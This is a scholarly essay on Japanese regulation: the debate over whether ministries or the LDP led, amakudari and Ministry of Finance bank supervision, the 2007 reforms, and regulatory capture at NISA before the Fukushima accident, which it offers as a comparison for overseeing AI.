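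Other scholars saw neither the state nor business as dominant. Richard Samuels (1987) described a "reciprocal consent" in which firms and ministries often cooperated without agreeing. Daniel Okimoto (1989) put more weight on networks. As Colignon and Usui explain, he thought officials could exercise power only through their ties with the private sector, including friendships from school, marriages, informal study groups and the jobs that retired officials took in companies. Karel van Wolferen went further and described a "System" in which officials, politicians and companies shared power and nobody was in overall charge.

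Pluralists thought power was more widely spread and politicians had gained a larger share of it. Michio Muramatsu and Ellis Krauss (1987) called Japan a case of "patterned pluralism", in which many groups competed for influence but most had settled ties to a party or ministry. In a survey of officials in 1977–78, they found signs that bureaucrats were losing power to LDP politicians. Takashi Inoguchi and Tomoaki Iwai (1987) studied the *zoku* politicians, whose importance is evidence against Johnson's view that the party kept interest groups away from officials.

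Kent Calder's work suggests that who led varied by industry. He found that the ministries for fields such as transport, construction and health became deeply dependent on politicians and the industries they regulated. These industries could not compete internationally and received substantial government help. Calder also thought that MITI had too little control over credit and too few former officials in the Diet to carry out its strategies alone.

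Ramseyer and Rosenbluth (1993) made the strongest case that the party led. They treated officials as agents whom the LDP used to carry out its wishes. Party leaders had no large policy staff, but they didn't need one because they could have officials write the policies. The leaders could also veto any important plan and block the promotion of disloyal officials. Johnson and Edward Keehn called the idea of legislative dominance in Japan "an absurd notion". Curtis's account also casts doubt on the party's power to block promotions, because he reports that strict laws and deep traditions protected officials from political interference in personnel matters.

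### Why obedience can look like independence

The evidence for Johnson's account often fits Ramseyer and Rosenbluth's equally well. Suppose a ministry can propose a safety standard anywhere from 0 to 10, and its officials would like 10. The LDP will reject anything above 6 and hold it against whoever proposed it. Sensible officials propose 6, and the party approves it unchanged. Now suppose that the party pays no attention and the officials themselves think 6 is right. They again propose 6, and it passes. In both cases the ministry writes the rule and the party never uses its veto, but in the first the party is in control.

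The smooth passage of bills through the LDP's review from 1959 proves little about who led, and neither does the opinion of insiders who spoke to The Japan Times that the party's decisions were those the bureaucracy wanted. Curtis says that politicians left officials alone during the years of rapid growth because they believed the officials' work served politicians' interests. That could be true whether officials followed the party's wishes without being told or did as they liked and happened to want the same things.

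The ministries' success in keeping their public corporations is similarly ambiguous. Susan Carpenter (2002), in *The Japanese Bureaucracy and Special Status Corporations*, presents it as a sign of bureaucratic power. Reform began in 1995, but by 1999 the number of these corporations had fallen by only fourteen. But she also reports that many LDP members had a stake in the corporations and opposed reform, so the ministries may have kept them because the party wanted them kept.

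The two accounts make different predictions when the party changes its mind. If the LDP's limit in the example falls from 6 to 4, obedient officials will propose 4, while independent ones will still propose 6. In the real case of the cartel law, the Fair Trade Commission wanted more power but made progress only after scandal and inflation had changed what the LDP needed from voters. This case suggests that the party led, as do the tax disputes Curtis describes, in which the party overruled the Ministry of Finance to protect its seats.

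But these were public fights about matters that voters noticed. Officials can follow the party's wishes only if they know them, and the threat of punishment works only if politicians can find out what officials have done. The LDP relied on the ministries for information, so officials may have had much more freedom on technical matters that never reached a party committee.

### A test in competition policy

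Proposals that officials dropped in advance do not appear in voting records, but interviews sometimes reveal them. For *The transforming Japanese state and governance in antimonopoly regulation*, Mogaki interviewed 19 people in 2011 and 2012, including eight civil servants and three politicians. The Fair Trade Commission is a hard test of the view that the party led, because the law requires its chairman and commissioners to act independently.

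Mogaki concluded that LDP politicians made the main decisions about competition law and that the commission proposed and carried out policy within limits they set. The minister formally responsible for the commission had mostly ceremonial duties. Yamanaka, who led the LDP committee for much of the period until he died in 2004, had much more influence. Officials briefed him informally before bringing a proposal to the committee, and he encouraged some ideas and rejected others. A retired official recalled that about ten politicians around Yamanaka decided how far the commission could go. An official at Keidanren, which had no reason to flatter the commission, also said Yamanaka decided these matters.

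This is direct evidence that officials checked what the party would accept before making a formal proposal. Someone who looked only at the committee's decisions might have concluded that it approved whatever the commission wanted.

The commission had more freedom in applying the law. It shaped the details of amendments, and interviewees said politicians did not formally intervene in individual cases, although one added that he could not speak for what happened through the "backdoor". Former officials also said Yamanaka followed his own judgement, even against a prime minister, rather than serving interest groups. If they were right, the party could control a regulator without passing on the wishes of business. But Yamanaka had been their patron, so they may have described him too generously.

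American pressure and a change of mind at Keidanren and MITI probably did more than Yamanaka to strengthen the commission. In trade talks in 1989 and 1990, the United States pressed Japan to enforce its competition law more strictly, and by the mid-1990s both Keidanren and MITI had come to support stricter enforcement. The commission's staff grew from 474 in 1990 to 791 in 2010. One retired official credited Yamanaka with making stronger enforcement possible when the Americans demanded it, but Yamanaka lost his seat early in 1990 and did not return to the Diet until 1993.

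The commission was small and had powerful enemies, so it needed a protector in the LDP. The Ministry of Finance controlled the budget and was in a much better position to bargain, so Mogaki's study does not show that the party led everywhere.

### What each account implies for a regulator

Most of these scholars were writing about economic policy, not safety. Their accounts nevertheless suggest different expectations about how a regulator would behave:

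| Account | Who led | What to expect from a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson | The ministries | It is strict or lenient according to the ministry's own plans for the industry. |
| Samuels | Neither ministries nor firms | It keeps its formal authority but avoids rules that threaten firms' control of their markets. |
| Okimoto | Networks of officials and firms | It achieves only what firms are willing to accept. |
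| Muramatsu and Krauss; Inoguchi and Iwai | Different groups in different fields | It is most lenient where the industry is well organised and has friends in the party. |
| Van Wolferen | Nobody | Known problems persist because nobody can order a change. |
| Ramseyer and Rosenbluth | The LDP | It is strict or lenient according to what helps the party stay in power. |

If the ministries led, their close ties with business did not necessarily mean capture. A ministry could use what it learned from firms to make them obey, and a retired official on a company's board might help enforce its wishes. Such a ministry could still neglect safety because it cared more about growth. The public would be no safer than under capture, but this would be capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense only if the industry had deliberately brought it about.

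If the party led the triangle, then on this model a regulator fails when the ruling party wants it to. Replacing the regulator's officials would achieve little, and so would making it legally independent, as the Fair Trade Commission found in 1968. If the industry could win over the politicians, it would not need to win over the regulator. But a party that depends on votes can turn against its donors when the public is angry enough, so the regulator's leniency may end suddenly.

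The evidence suggests that the LDP led on changes in the law. It could stop or revive a bill, and officials and business acted as if they knew this. There is much less evidence that it led on inspections, permits and informal guidance, which make up most of a regulator's work and which politicians had less reason to watch. A ministry could follow the party's wishes when drafting a law but still decide largely for itself whether to enforce it.

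## Jobs after government and the supervision of Japanese banks

The jobs officials hoped to take after leaving a ministry may have influenced how strictly they enforced its rules. Banking is the best place to look for this effect because the Ministry of Finance (MOF) inspected Japan's banks until 1998 and its retired officials sat on many of their boards. Researchers also have enough figures on capital and lending to compare banks that took these officials with banks that did not.

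### Why ministries arranged the jobs

Ministries needed *amakudari* partly because of how they promoted people. Jones explains in *The Influence of Amakudari on the Japanese Legal System* that officials on the elite track were promoted in step with everyone who joined the same year, until there were too few senior posts. Only one of them could become vice-minister, usually the highest post for a career official. By custom, officials from the same year did not give one another orders, so the others had to leave, often well before the usual retirement age of 60. The ministry could hardly dismiss them, because the law protected their jobs, so it found them good positions elsewhere.

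These positions also made up for low pay. *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (Incerti, 2025) cites an estimate that civil servants earned 11% less than the national average wage in 1989, although many had degrees from the best universities. Incerti argues that a ministry had to offer all its recruits some security because it could not tell which of them would reach the top. Of the 538 senior officials who retired in the year to August 2000, 485 had a new post within three months.

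Officials below the elite track were harder to place. According to the Nippon.com article *Ending “Amakudari” Descent from Heaven at Last?* (2017), ministries acquired so many affiliated agencies partly because they needed jobs for these officials.

Because the ministry arranged officials' jobs after government, they did not have to bargain with companies themselves. An inspector who had been strict with one bank could still hope that MOF would find him a post at another. But MOF needed banks to keep taking its retirees, and some might have stopped if it had treated the whole industry harshly. The ministry may therefore have been more tempted to be lenient than any one inspector was.

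From 1962, the law required officials to wait two years before joining a company in a sector they had regulated during their last five years in office, unless the National Personnel Authority, which oversees the civil service, gave them permission. Many spent the wait at a public corporation. According to *The role of financial elites in banking supervision in Japan* (Hotori, 2016), the MOF usually found its senior officials a comfortable post first, such as a seat on the board of a public financial institution. It expected them to leave after four to six years for a second job, which was often the more important one.

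### Four paths out of the ministry

Colignon and Usui distinguish four paths that retiring officials took. "Amakudari" can mean all four or only the move to a private company.

| Path | Where officials went | Example of its size |
|---|---|---|
| *Amakudari* in the narrow sense | Private companies | 873 directors at 2,220 listed firms in 1994 |
| *Yokosuberi*, "sideslip" | Public corporations | 359 of 811 board seats in 1998 |
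| *Wataridori*, "migratory bird" | Several jobs in turn | 280 of the 873 company directors in 1994 |
| *Chii riyo*, "position exploitation" | Political office | 47 of the LDP's 238 lower-house members after the 2000 election |

The 873 former officials who were company directors held only 2% of all board seats, but 28% of the firms had at least one. About a third came from MOF and its tax agency, and most of the next third came from the construction ministry and MITI.

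Former officials were more common at the biggest companies, and their numbers grew. Colignon and Usui use figures that Ulrike Schaede, a scholar of Japanese business, collected on the 100 largest firms. Between 1979 and 1991, the number of these firms with a former official on the board rose from 35 to 67, and the number of former officials on their boards rose from 58 to 177. Just over half of the 177 had come by way of a public corporation.

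The government's own statistics understated amakudari. The National Personnel Authority's yearly count fell sharply after the mid-1980s, and some observers concluded that the practice was dying out. But the authority counted only officials who asked its permission to join a private company because the move might involve a conflict of interest. An official who first spent two years at a public corporation didn't need to ask. Newspaper reports in 2000 and 2001 estimated that the count covered less than 10% of senior retirees, while the researcher Kyu Chul Cho put it at 20% to 30%. Schaede's count of directors is also incomplete, because companies hired some retired officials as advisers, who did not sit on the board.

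Rules that limited the practice directly were slow to work. In 1979 the Diet decided that former officials should hold no more than half the board seats at a major class of public corporation. They still held 71% in 1981 and about 52% in 1993.

None of these counts shows that the retirees changed anything. Kent Calder thought amakudari had only a marginal effect on the economy, and pointed out that officials who retired into banking went mainly to small banks rather than the big city banks. He believed companies wanted retired officials mainly to learn early what regulators were planning. Koichi Nakano reasoned that telecommunications companies could not have gained much from the officials they hired, because they were administrators with no technical training.

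Nakano's argument is not very convincing, because a company might hire an administrator for his contacts and not need technical skills. Cho's survey of 331 former officials found that some firms wanted expertise, while others wanted help with government contracts and loans or someone to interpret the ministry's rules. Calder's point about small banks is a good reason to doubt that amakudari steered the whole economy, but a weaker reason to doubt that it affected supervision, because a ministry can neglect small banks as easily as large ones.

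Nakano may still be right that the posts were spoils. If companies took retired officials because they feared the ministry, the ministry had a reason to keep its powers, but not necessarily to use them gently.

### How MOF inspected the banks

Hotori notes that Japanese bank supervision relied more on supervisors' judgement than on fixed rules. This discretion allowed inspectors to overlook problems if they wanted to. It also meant that conscientious inspectors needed considerable skill, which MOF did little to develop.

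Hotori traced the careers of all 49 people who ran MOF's Financial Inspection Department between 1927 and 1998. From 1981 onwards, directors stayed only 14 months on average. Of the 28 who held the job after mid-1965, 22 had studied law at the University of Tokyo. American occupation officials had tried to make it a job for specialists, and for a while directors stayed almost two years and more of them had studied economics, but MOF then returned to its earlier practice.

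The Bank of Japan, the central bank, also examined banks. The heads of its examination department stayed for about two years on average, and many of them were economists. Land and share prices soared in the late 1980s, and in 1987 the Bank of Japan began to check how banks managed their risks. MOF still mainly checked whether banks obeyed the law and its own guidelines, and it was slow to notice their excessive risks. Prices collapsed in the early 1990s and left the banks with large loans that borrowers could not repay.

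Generalists who changed jobs every 14 months might have missed the danger even if banks had never hired any of them. Hotori also cites work by Hisahiko Saito, who found that inspectors in several cases had accurate information about a bank's problems, but their superiors did not act on it because the government was optimistic about the economy. This suggests that more skilled inspectors would not have been enough. The superiors' inaction fits political control at least as well as capture, although officials close to the banks would also have found it easy to share the government's optimism.

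### Banks with and without retired officials

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of amakudari is *Did Amakudari Undermine the Effectiveness of Regulator Monitoring in Japan?* (2001), by the economists Horiuchi and Shimizu. According to Hotori, the study compared regional banks that took retired officials with those that did not, covering more than 120 banks and about 200 officials between 1977 and 1992.

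Among other things, they measured banks' capital, the part of a bank's funds that belongs to its owners and absorbs its losses. They concluded that ties to retired officials had allowed banks to take more risks, and attributed this to implicit collusion, an unspoken version of the bargain in Laffont and Tirole's model.

The comparison cannot show by itself that the ties caused the risk-taking, because weaker banks may have sought out officials. Incerti notes that Horiuchi and Shimizu's own work suggests that weaker firms hired officials more often. A bank in trouble has more reason than a healthy one to want a connection to the ministry that can punish it. Banks with MOF retirees might therefore have had less capital than the rest even if the retirees changed nothing and MOF treated every bank alike.

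The sample also included both established regional banks and former mutual loan associations, most of which became second-tier regional banks in 1989. Hotori's figures for 1985 to 1999 show that the second-tier banks had less capital on average (3.1% of assets, against 3.7% for the established banks), and he says they generally took more risks during the boom. Many of the retired officials he traced went to second-tier banks. If a comparison of banks with and without retired officials mixes the two types, some of the difference it finds may come from the type of bank rather than from the officials.

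The study could also have understated the effect. If inspectors were lenient with every bank that might one day employ them, banks without retired officials would have benefited too, and comparing them with banks that had retired officials would not reveal this leniency. Detecting it would require a comparison with inspectors who had no prospect of such a job.

Figures on capital and lending also don't show what the inspectors did. Evidence from the inspections themselves would be better. It might show, for example, that MOF found the same fault at two banks and let the one with a former MOF official on its board take longer to correct it.

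### Did the officials come before or after the trouble?

*Monitoring the Monitors* (van Rixtel and Hassink, 2002) compares three explanations of amakudari in banking by examining whether weak banks attracted officials and what happened after the officials arrived.

If the posts were only a reward for retiring officials, a bank's recent results should not affect how many it received. If MOF and the Bank of Japan sent officials to monitor struggling banks, or if banks were buying influence, the officials should arrive after profits fell. Lending should then become safer if the officials were there to monitor, and riskier if the banks were buying influence.

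Van Rixtel and Hassink found that banks appointed more former officials after their profits fell. After the appointments, profits recovered and lending to risky industries grew. They concluded that troubled banks were seeking influence so that they could make more risky loans, and that the practice harmed efforts to keep the banking system safe.

Van Rixtel and Hassink's study makes it harder to blame the officials for all the weaknesses of the banks they joined, because some of those weaknesses existed before the officials arrived. But a tendency for weak banks to hire officials would not explain why those banks then took more risks, and on this point the study supports Horiuchi and Shimizu.

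Another possible explanation is that managers of a failing bank have little left to lose, so they may gamble on risky loans in the hope of a quick recovery, whether or not they have ties to the ministry. During the boom, such loans would have raised profits for a time. To rule this out, researchers would need to check whether lending became just as risky at equally troubled banks that brought in new directors from outside MOF and the Bank of Japan.

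### Former inspectors who ran banks cautiously

Hotori offers the main evidence on the other side. He chose three established regional banks where former officials held the top positions during the boom and compared their averages for 1985 to 1999 with those for all banks of that type. The presidents of Joyo Bank and Nishi-Nippon Bank had each run MOF's inspection department, and Oita Bank had two presidents in a row from the Bank of Japan.

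| | Yearly growth in lending | Capital as a share of assets | Return on assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All established regional banks | 5.9% | 3.7% | 0.16% |
| Joyo | 5.4% | 4.0% | 0.13% |
| Oita | 5.3% | 3.2% | 0.18% |
| Nishi-Nippon | 5.4% | 3.8% | 0.15% |

All three banks expanded their lending more slowly than average, and two of them held more capital. Joyo's managers told its branches early in 1990 to stop increasing their loans. Oita's managers turned down all but one of the projects under a 1987 law that encouraged local governments to build holiday resorts, many of which later failed. The project they backed, a Hello Kitty theme park, made money.

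These cases show that a bank could have a former official in charge and still behave sensibly. But the banks differed only slightly from the average. Lending that grows at 5.3% a year instead of 5.9% is only about 8% lower after fifteen years. Hotori also relied partly on interviews with the banks' former presidents, who had reason to remember themselves as cautious. Oita's presidents came from the central bank, so only two of the banks are direct evidence about MOF.

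Hotori left the second-tier banks out of this comparison, and several of them did badly under former officials. But he argues that their trouble often began before the officials arrived or had another cause. Tokuyo City Bank was already in serious difficulty in 1990, when MOF informally asked Kunio Otani, a former head of inspection, to take it over, and it failed in 1997. A former Bank of Japan official became president of Hyogo Bank in 1981, but his predecessor stayed on as chairman and kept the real power. The bank's lending grew by 16% a year in the late 1980s, twice the average for second-tier banks, and it failed in 1995.

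Another former head of inspection, Hiroshi Kubota, reluctantly joined Nippon Credit Bank in 1993, after it had taken on too much risk. Prosecutors later accused him of hiding its bad loans. Two courts found him guilty, but the last court to hear the case acquitted him in 2011.

Hotori disagrees with Horiuchi and Shimizu less than it seems. Hotori asks whether former inspectors managed banks badly and finds little sign that they did, while Horiuchi and Shimizu suspect that MOF supervised banks less strictly once its retirees had joined them. Both could be right, because a former inspector might have run his own bank carefully while his old colleagues supervised other banks loosely. Hotori also studied only the people at the top of the inspection service, who may have been more cautious than the other officials among the 200 or so in Horiuchi and Shimizu's sample.

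Together, the bank studies make it likely that weak banks attracted MOF officials, and plausible that the ministry was then too lenient with those banks. They do not show how much of Japan's banking crisis amakudari caused. Hotori mainly blames bank presidents who had risen through their own banks, along with the government's policy of economic expansion, and neither cause requires a retired official on the board.

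### Loans and contracts in return for jobs

Newer research looks at favours that are easier to count than lenient inspections. *Regulatory capture in public procurement* (Asai, Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2021) followed individual companies over time and checked whether each won more government contracts as retired officials joined it. This removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as size or reputation, which can distort a simple comparison between banks. The study found evidence that companies gave officials jobs in exchange for contracts. The organisations behind the officials seemed to be heavily involved, so the deals did not look like private arrangements between one official and one company. This is good evidence for the kind of ministry-run exchange that critics of amakudari describe.

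Incerti studied government loans to companies between 2009 and 2019. He matched companies that hired a retired official with similar companies that did not, and compared the change in their loans. The companies that hired an official held about 3 billion yen (roughly $20 million) more in government loans after two or three years, but the difference disappeared by the fifth year. Officials from MOF and METI accounted for the increase, and those from other ministries had no apparent effect. MOF and METI have the most control over finance and industrial policy, so one would expect this pattern if companies were hiring officials for their influence.

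These results also call for caution. When Incerti required companies to match over two earlier years instead of one, the overall result was no longer statistically significant, though the immediate effect of hiring from MOF or METI was significant. Companies that hired officials also had less than half the return on investment of those that did not, which is consistent with the finding that troubled banks took in officials.

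Investors seem to value some of these appointments. Incerti looked at companies' share prices on the day newspapers reported that they had hired a vice-minister or assistant vice-minister. The share price rose by about 2.2% more than expected if the official was to be an adviser, manager or executive, but barely moved if the official was to be a director. Incerti suggests that investors valued the officials' connections but did not expect them to be good at overseeing management.

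Lenient supervision, however, is harder for outsiders to notice than a loan or contract, because the ministry is failing to act rather than spending public money and leaving a record. It is also harder for the bank to be sure it has received leniency. Evidence that officials traded contracts for jobs makes it more believable that they traded leniency too, but it can't replace evidence from inspections.

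### Bank supervision leaves the Ministry of Finance

MOF lost control of bank inspection after a scandal. Prosecutors arrested two of its inspectors for bribery in January 1998, and the ministry disciplined 112 officials over a wider wining-and-dining affair. Later that year the government moved the inspection department from MOF to a new agency, which became the Financial Services Agency (FSA) in 2000. The new agency's first head was a senior prosecutor. In 1999 the agency formally began to check how banks managed risk, twelve years after the Bank of Japan began doing so.

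The reform can't show whether supervision became stricter because the new agency had weaker ties to the banks, since too much else changed. The agency had new leaders and new methods, and it began work during a banking crisis, when the public was furious with MOF. A ministry that kept all its old ties might also have become stricter under that pressure. Hotori sees the split partly as a victory for politicians in a struggle for power with bureaucrats, which fits the evidence that the LDP could turn against a ministry when voters were angry.

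Officials continued to move into banks, but in smaller numbers. Incerti counts 28 MOF officials who retired to private banks after the government tightened its rules on retirement jobs in 2008. Another 115 officials went to *shinkin* banks, small local institutions that resemble credit unions, and 90 of them came from regional finance bureaus. Hotori notes that these bureaus, which were part of MOF, had supervised the shinkin banks. Only four officials went to shinkin banks from the FSA, although the FSA is much smaller than MOF.

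Jones found that in March 2015 both the president and the chairman of the Bank of Yokohama, one of the largest regional banks, were former top MOF officials. The bank's other directors included former officials of MITI and the Bank of Japan. MOF had stopped supervising banks almost seventeen years earlier, in 1998. If banks had wanted MOF retirees only to soften its inspections, they should have lost interest then. Yokohama's appointments suggest that banks also valued these officials for something else, such as their wider connections, or that the posts had become a tradition. Either possibility slightly weakens the case that the earlier appointments were rewards for leniency.

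### The 2007 law and the education ministry

The Diet tried to end ministry-arranged amakudari by revising the National Public Service Act in 2007. The new rules took effect in 2008. Ministries may no longer ask companies to hire their officials or give companies information about them. Serving officials may not look for jobs at companies they deal with, and former officials may not ask their old ministry for favours. Officials must also report the jobs they take, and the government publishes the reports every year. A surveillance commission watches for breaches.

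It is less clear whether the two-year wait still applies. Incerti writes that officials must still wait two years before joining an organisation they directly oversaw, but *Ending “Amakudari” Descent from Heaven at Last?* describes the wait as part of the old law.

The biggest known breach came to light in 2017 at the education ministry. The Tokyo Foundation's *Getting to the Root of Amakudari* (2017) describes how ministry officials had been finding university jobs for retiring colleagues. According to *Ending “Amakudari” Descent from Heaven at Last?*, the ministry's final report identified 62 illegal acts. Forty-three officials resigned or faced suspension, including the vice-minister, Kihei Maekawa.

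Forty of the 62 acts involved one man, Kazuo Shimanuki. He worked in the ministry's personnel division until he retired in 2009, then arranged jobs for departing officials at universities, foundations and companies. His role shows how easily a ministry can get round a ban on arranging jobs when a retired colleague is willing to do it. Sometimes, though, the personnel division arranged the jobs itself.

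According to a former member of the division, moving an official to a national university was just a transfer until 2004, because the universities were part of the ministry. The division carried on in the same way after they became separate bodies, and its staff did not think of this as amakudari. If this account is true, the practice could survive without anyone planning a corrupt exchange. But the universities still depended on the ministry that was sending them its staff, so their reasons for accepting may have been less innocent.

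The law also left gaps. Hiromichi Endo, a former education ministry official, pointed out that the ban on seeking jobs at companies under an official's authority covers only the official's latest post. Elite officials change posts often, so one could regulate a company for years, transfer to another division and then apply for a job at the company.

The yearly reports give a much fuller picture of where officials go. Incerti used the reports for 2009 to 2019, which list more than 12,000 first jobs after government. Slightly more than half of these jobs were at nonprofit organisations or public corporations. Among the highest-ranking officials, however, 51% went to large companies listed on the stock market.

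Some ministries regularly sent officials to the same nonprofits and also gave those nonprofits contracts. The Japan Forest Foundation, for example, hired 41 officials from the agriculture ministry and won 305 of its contracts, worth over 2.5 billion yen. Incerti estimates that having a former official as a director added about 50 million yen to the value of the contracts a nonprofit negotiated without competitive bidding. He found no such effect for officials who had joined straight from government, perhaps because officials waited before taking these posts.

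This arrangement wastes public money, but it may reduce the danger to supervision. A ministry that can create jobs for its former officials at nonprofits it funds has less need to please the companies it regulates. The benefit is limited because the most senior officials, who have the most influence over how a ministry treats a company, are also the most likely to take jobs at big companies.

Incerti's records end in 2019, so they can't show whether the education ministry scandal had a lasting effect. In 2025 he described the government's reports as scattered over thousands of files and databases, in formats that make it hard for the public to track which officials took which jobs. The reports also cover only the first job after government. If an official spends a few years at a nonprofit and then joins a bank, they list only the nonprofit. The old statistics similarly missed officials who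 had gone to a public corporation first.

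## The nuclear safety regulator before and after Fukushima

Nuclear regulation is the closest Japanese case to the oversight of a hazardous new technology such as AI. The regulator had to prevent rare but very serious accidents, and it knew less about the plants than the companies that ran them did. Japan also moved the regulator to a different part of government after the Fukushima accident, so its behaviour before and after can be compared.

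The accident began on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Emergency generators started, but a tsunami flooded most of them within an hour. Reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown, and without power the staff could not cool it properly. The cores of Units 1 to 3 melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

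### A regulator inside METI

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), set up in 2001, was Japan's main nuclear safety regulator. It was part of METI, which also promoted nuclear power to make Japan less dependent on imported fuel. The head of NISA therefore answered to the same minister as the officials who wanted more reactors. CAISI, in the US Department of Commerce, is in a somewhat similar position.

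A second body outside METI, the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), wrote safety guidelines and advised the government, but it could not penalise a company that broke the law. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), a comparison of the inquiries into the accident, reports that nobody had clearly divided the work between the two bodies, so it was hard to hold either responsible.

NISA also had far less money and technical knowledge than the power companies. Its officials had trouble catching up technically because the bureaucracy preferred generalists, as it did for bank inspectors at the Ministry of Finance.

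### The findings of the Diet's commission

The Cabinet, the Diet, TEPCO and a think tank founded by the journalist Yoichi Funabashi each set up an inquiry into the accident. The Diet's commission consisted of ten outside experts, who interviewed 1,167 people and could use the Diet's powers to obtain documents. The National Diet of Japan's *Official Report of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) attributes the accident to collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and describes this as a typical example of regulatory capture. The commission's findings are serious, but they point to more than one kind of capture, and some may not be capture at all.

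According to the commission, NISA told operators that they did not need to plan for a total loss of power, the kind of failure that later led to the meltdowns, because it was unlikely and other safeguards existed. NISA then asked the operators to write a report explaining why such planning was unnecessary. The commission had to invoke its legal powers to get evidence of this exchange after NISA failed to respond to several requests.

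NISA reached its conclusion before it asked for the report, so it seems to have already shared the operators' view and wanted a document to support it. That fits cultural capture better than information capture, although NISA did rely on the operators to make the technical case. If the operators had misled NISA, it would have seen their analysis before reaching its conclusion. Officials who were simply protecting METI's nuclear policy might also have acted this way.

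The findings on earthquakes are mostly about delay. TEPCO had designed Units 1 to 3 to withstand shaking of 265 gal, a unit of ground acceleration, which the commission considered remarkably low. The NSC issued new guidelines in 2006, and NISA asked operators to check their existing plants against them. NISA accepted TEPCO's interim report on Unit 5, which assumed shaking of 600 gal but covered only the reactor building and seven of the many other important safety installations. The full check was due in June 2009, but TEPCO decided on its own to postpone it to January 2016. TEPCO had learned that the plant needed many reinforcements, but by March 2011 it had made none on Units 1 to 3. NISA knew the work was necessary and left it to TEPCO.

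NISA had less power to act than this suggests. Funabashi's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, a follow-up inquiry that the think tank finished in 2020, explains that no law allowed regulators to make an existing plant meet new standards. They could only ask a company to check its plant and hope that it would make the improvements. It is also possible that the missing reinforcements did not contribute to the accident. The Cabinet's inquiry and the think tank's first inquiry considered it unlikely that the earthquake had critically damaged the plant, and TEPCO denied that it had. Only the Diet's commission considered such damage a serious possibility.

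The delay is still good evidence about how NISA supervised TEPCO. Even without the power to give an order, NISA could have told the public that TEPCO had missed its deadline. METI wanted the reactors to keep running, so its officials had little reason to embarrass the company. In this respect, the dual mandate probably did some harm.

### What NISA knew about tsunamis

According to the Diet's commission, NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. They also knew that a smaller one could disable the seawater pumps and damage a reactor core. NISA made no rule about these risks and gave TEPCO no specific instructions. It kept no records of its evaluations and published nothing, so outsiders could not object. It estimated tsunami heights with a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The power companies had improperly influenced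 the choice of this method, and NISA adopted it without checking whether it was sound.

Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance* uses court testimony and prosecutors' records, made public between 2017 and 2019, to show how much more TEPCO knew. In 2002 a government earthquake research body had warned that a large tsunami-causing earthquake could occur anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. In 2008, at the request of TEPCO's engineers, a contractor calculated that such an earthquake could cause a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at the plant, which stood 10 metres above sea level.

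The engineers began to study breakwaters and seawalls. But in July 2008 a senior executive, Sakae Muto, decided to keep the old estimate while the Society of Civil Engineers researched the question. One of the engineers, Makoto Takao, testified that he "lost heart" at this. Another manager thought Muto was buying time. TEPCO did not give NISA the 15.7-metre figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

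This is the clearest example of information capture in the case, because NISA could not act on a calculation it had not seen. That only partly excuses NISA, since the 2002 warning was public and NISA could have ordered its own calculation.

It is less certain that a stricter regulator would have prevented the accident. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable to evacuees who had sued it. The majority thought that a seawall built for the tsunami TEPCO's contractor had predicted would probably not have kept out the real one, which was much larger. One of the four judges dissented, partly because watertight buildings might have protected the power supply. The ruling was about what caused the accident, so NISA could still have neglected its duty.

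### An American measure and a delayed rule

The commission also criticised NISA for withholding US safety measures from TEPCO. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US nuclear regulator ordered American plants to prepare to keep their reactors cool even if a fire or explosion destroyed a large part of the site. These measures were in section B.5.b of the order. The commission thought that the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed them on and TEPCO had put them in place.

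TEPCO's own inquiry made the same complaint, though the company had an interest in sharing the blame. If the complaint is right, the regulator knew something that the company did not, which is the opposite of information capture. The industry also could not have deliberately blocked a measure it had not heard about, so this failure is not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. The commission attributed the failure to a negative attitude towards new ideas from abroad. Secrecy about terrorism may also have contributed.

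The evidence of deliberate influence is better for the rules on severe accidents, which are accidents worse than a plant is designed to withstand. In 1991 an NSC panel said that operators should prepare for such accidents as they saw fit and that the authorities should not regulate the details. The operators' preparations covered equipment failures and human error but not earthquakes or tsunamis. Some of the emergency equipment was weaker than the equipment for normal operation.

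In 2010 the regulators began to move towards binding rules, as regulators in other countries had done. The power companies wanted to avoid lawsuits and expensive changes to existing reactors, so they lobbied hard through their trade association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies, to slow the regulators down. No binding rule was in force when the tsunami struck.

This finding comes closest of all the commission's findings to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. The public had a clear interest in the rule, and the industry deliberately worked to delay it. But the commission's summary gives no evidence of how fast the regulators would have moved without the lobbying. They had left the matter to the operators for almost twenty years, and it is hard to believe that they would have finished the rule and the companies would have carried it out within a few months.

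### Explanations that do not need capture

The other inquiries agreed that the regulators had failed but gave different reasons. The Cabinet's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, which interviewed 772 people, said little about cosy ties. The committee seemed to think that the regulators were too small, knew too little and had too little authority over the operators, according to the description of its report in *Lessons From Fukushima*. The think tank's first inquiry put more weight on history. For decades the government had promoted nuclear power as a dream source of energy, and politicians, officials, companies and engineers had come to regard a serious accident in Japan as inconceivable. TEPCO's inquiry said nobody could have anticipated such a large tsunami, but the company abandoned much of this defence within a year.

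The Diet commission's verdict is somewhat more credible because of who asked for the inquiry. The DPJ was in power in 2011, and the LDP demanded an inquiry separate from the Cabinet's, partly because it feared that the Cabinet's would blame earlier LDP governments. The Diet commission still gave the harshest account of the system those governments had built.

The commission's verdict is still broader than its evidence. It said that a lack of expertise had resulted in capture. But an agency can lack expertise because the government has not paid for it, and its mistakes may then happen to suit the industry without any industry influence. The Carnegie Endowment's suggestion that NISA relied too much on industry experts is consistent with either capture or underfunding.

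Fear of lawsuits is another possible explanation. If residents sued to close an old reactor and the regulator then adopted a stricter standard that the reactor did not meet, the residents could cite that standard as evidence that the reactor was unsafe. Officials who had approved the reactor would look negligent, and the company might have to shut it down. The officials and the company therefore both had a reason to keep the old standard, and neither needed to persuade the other.

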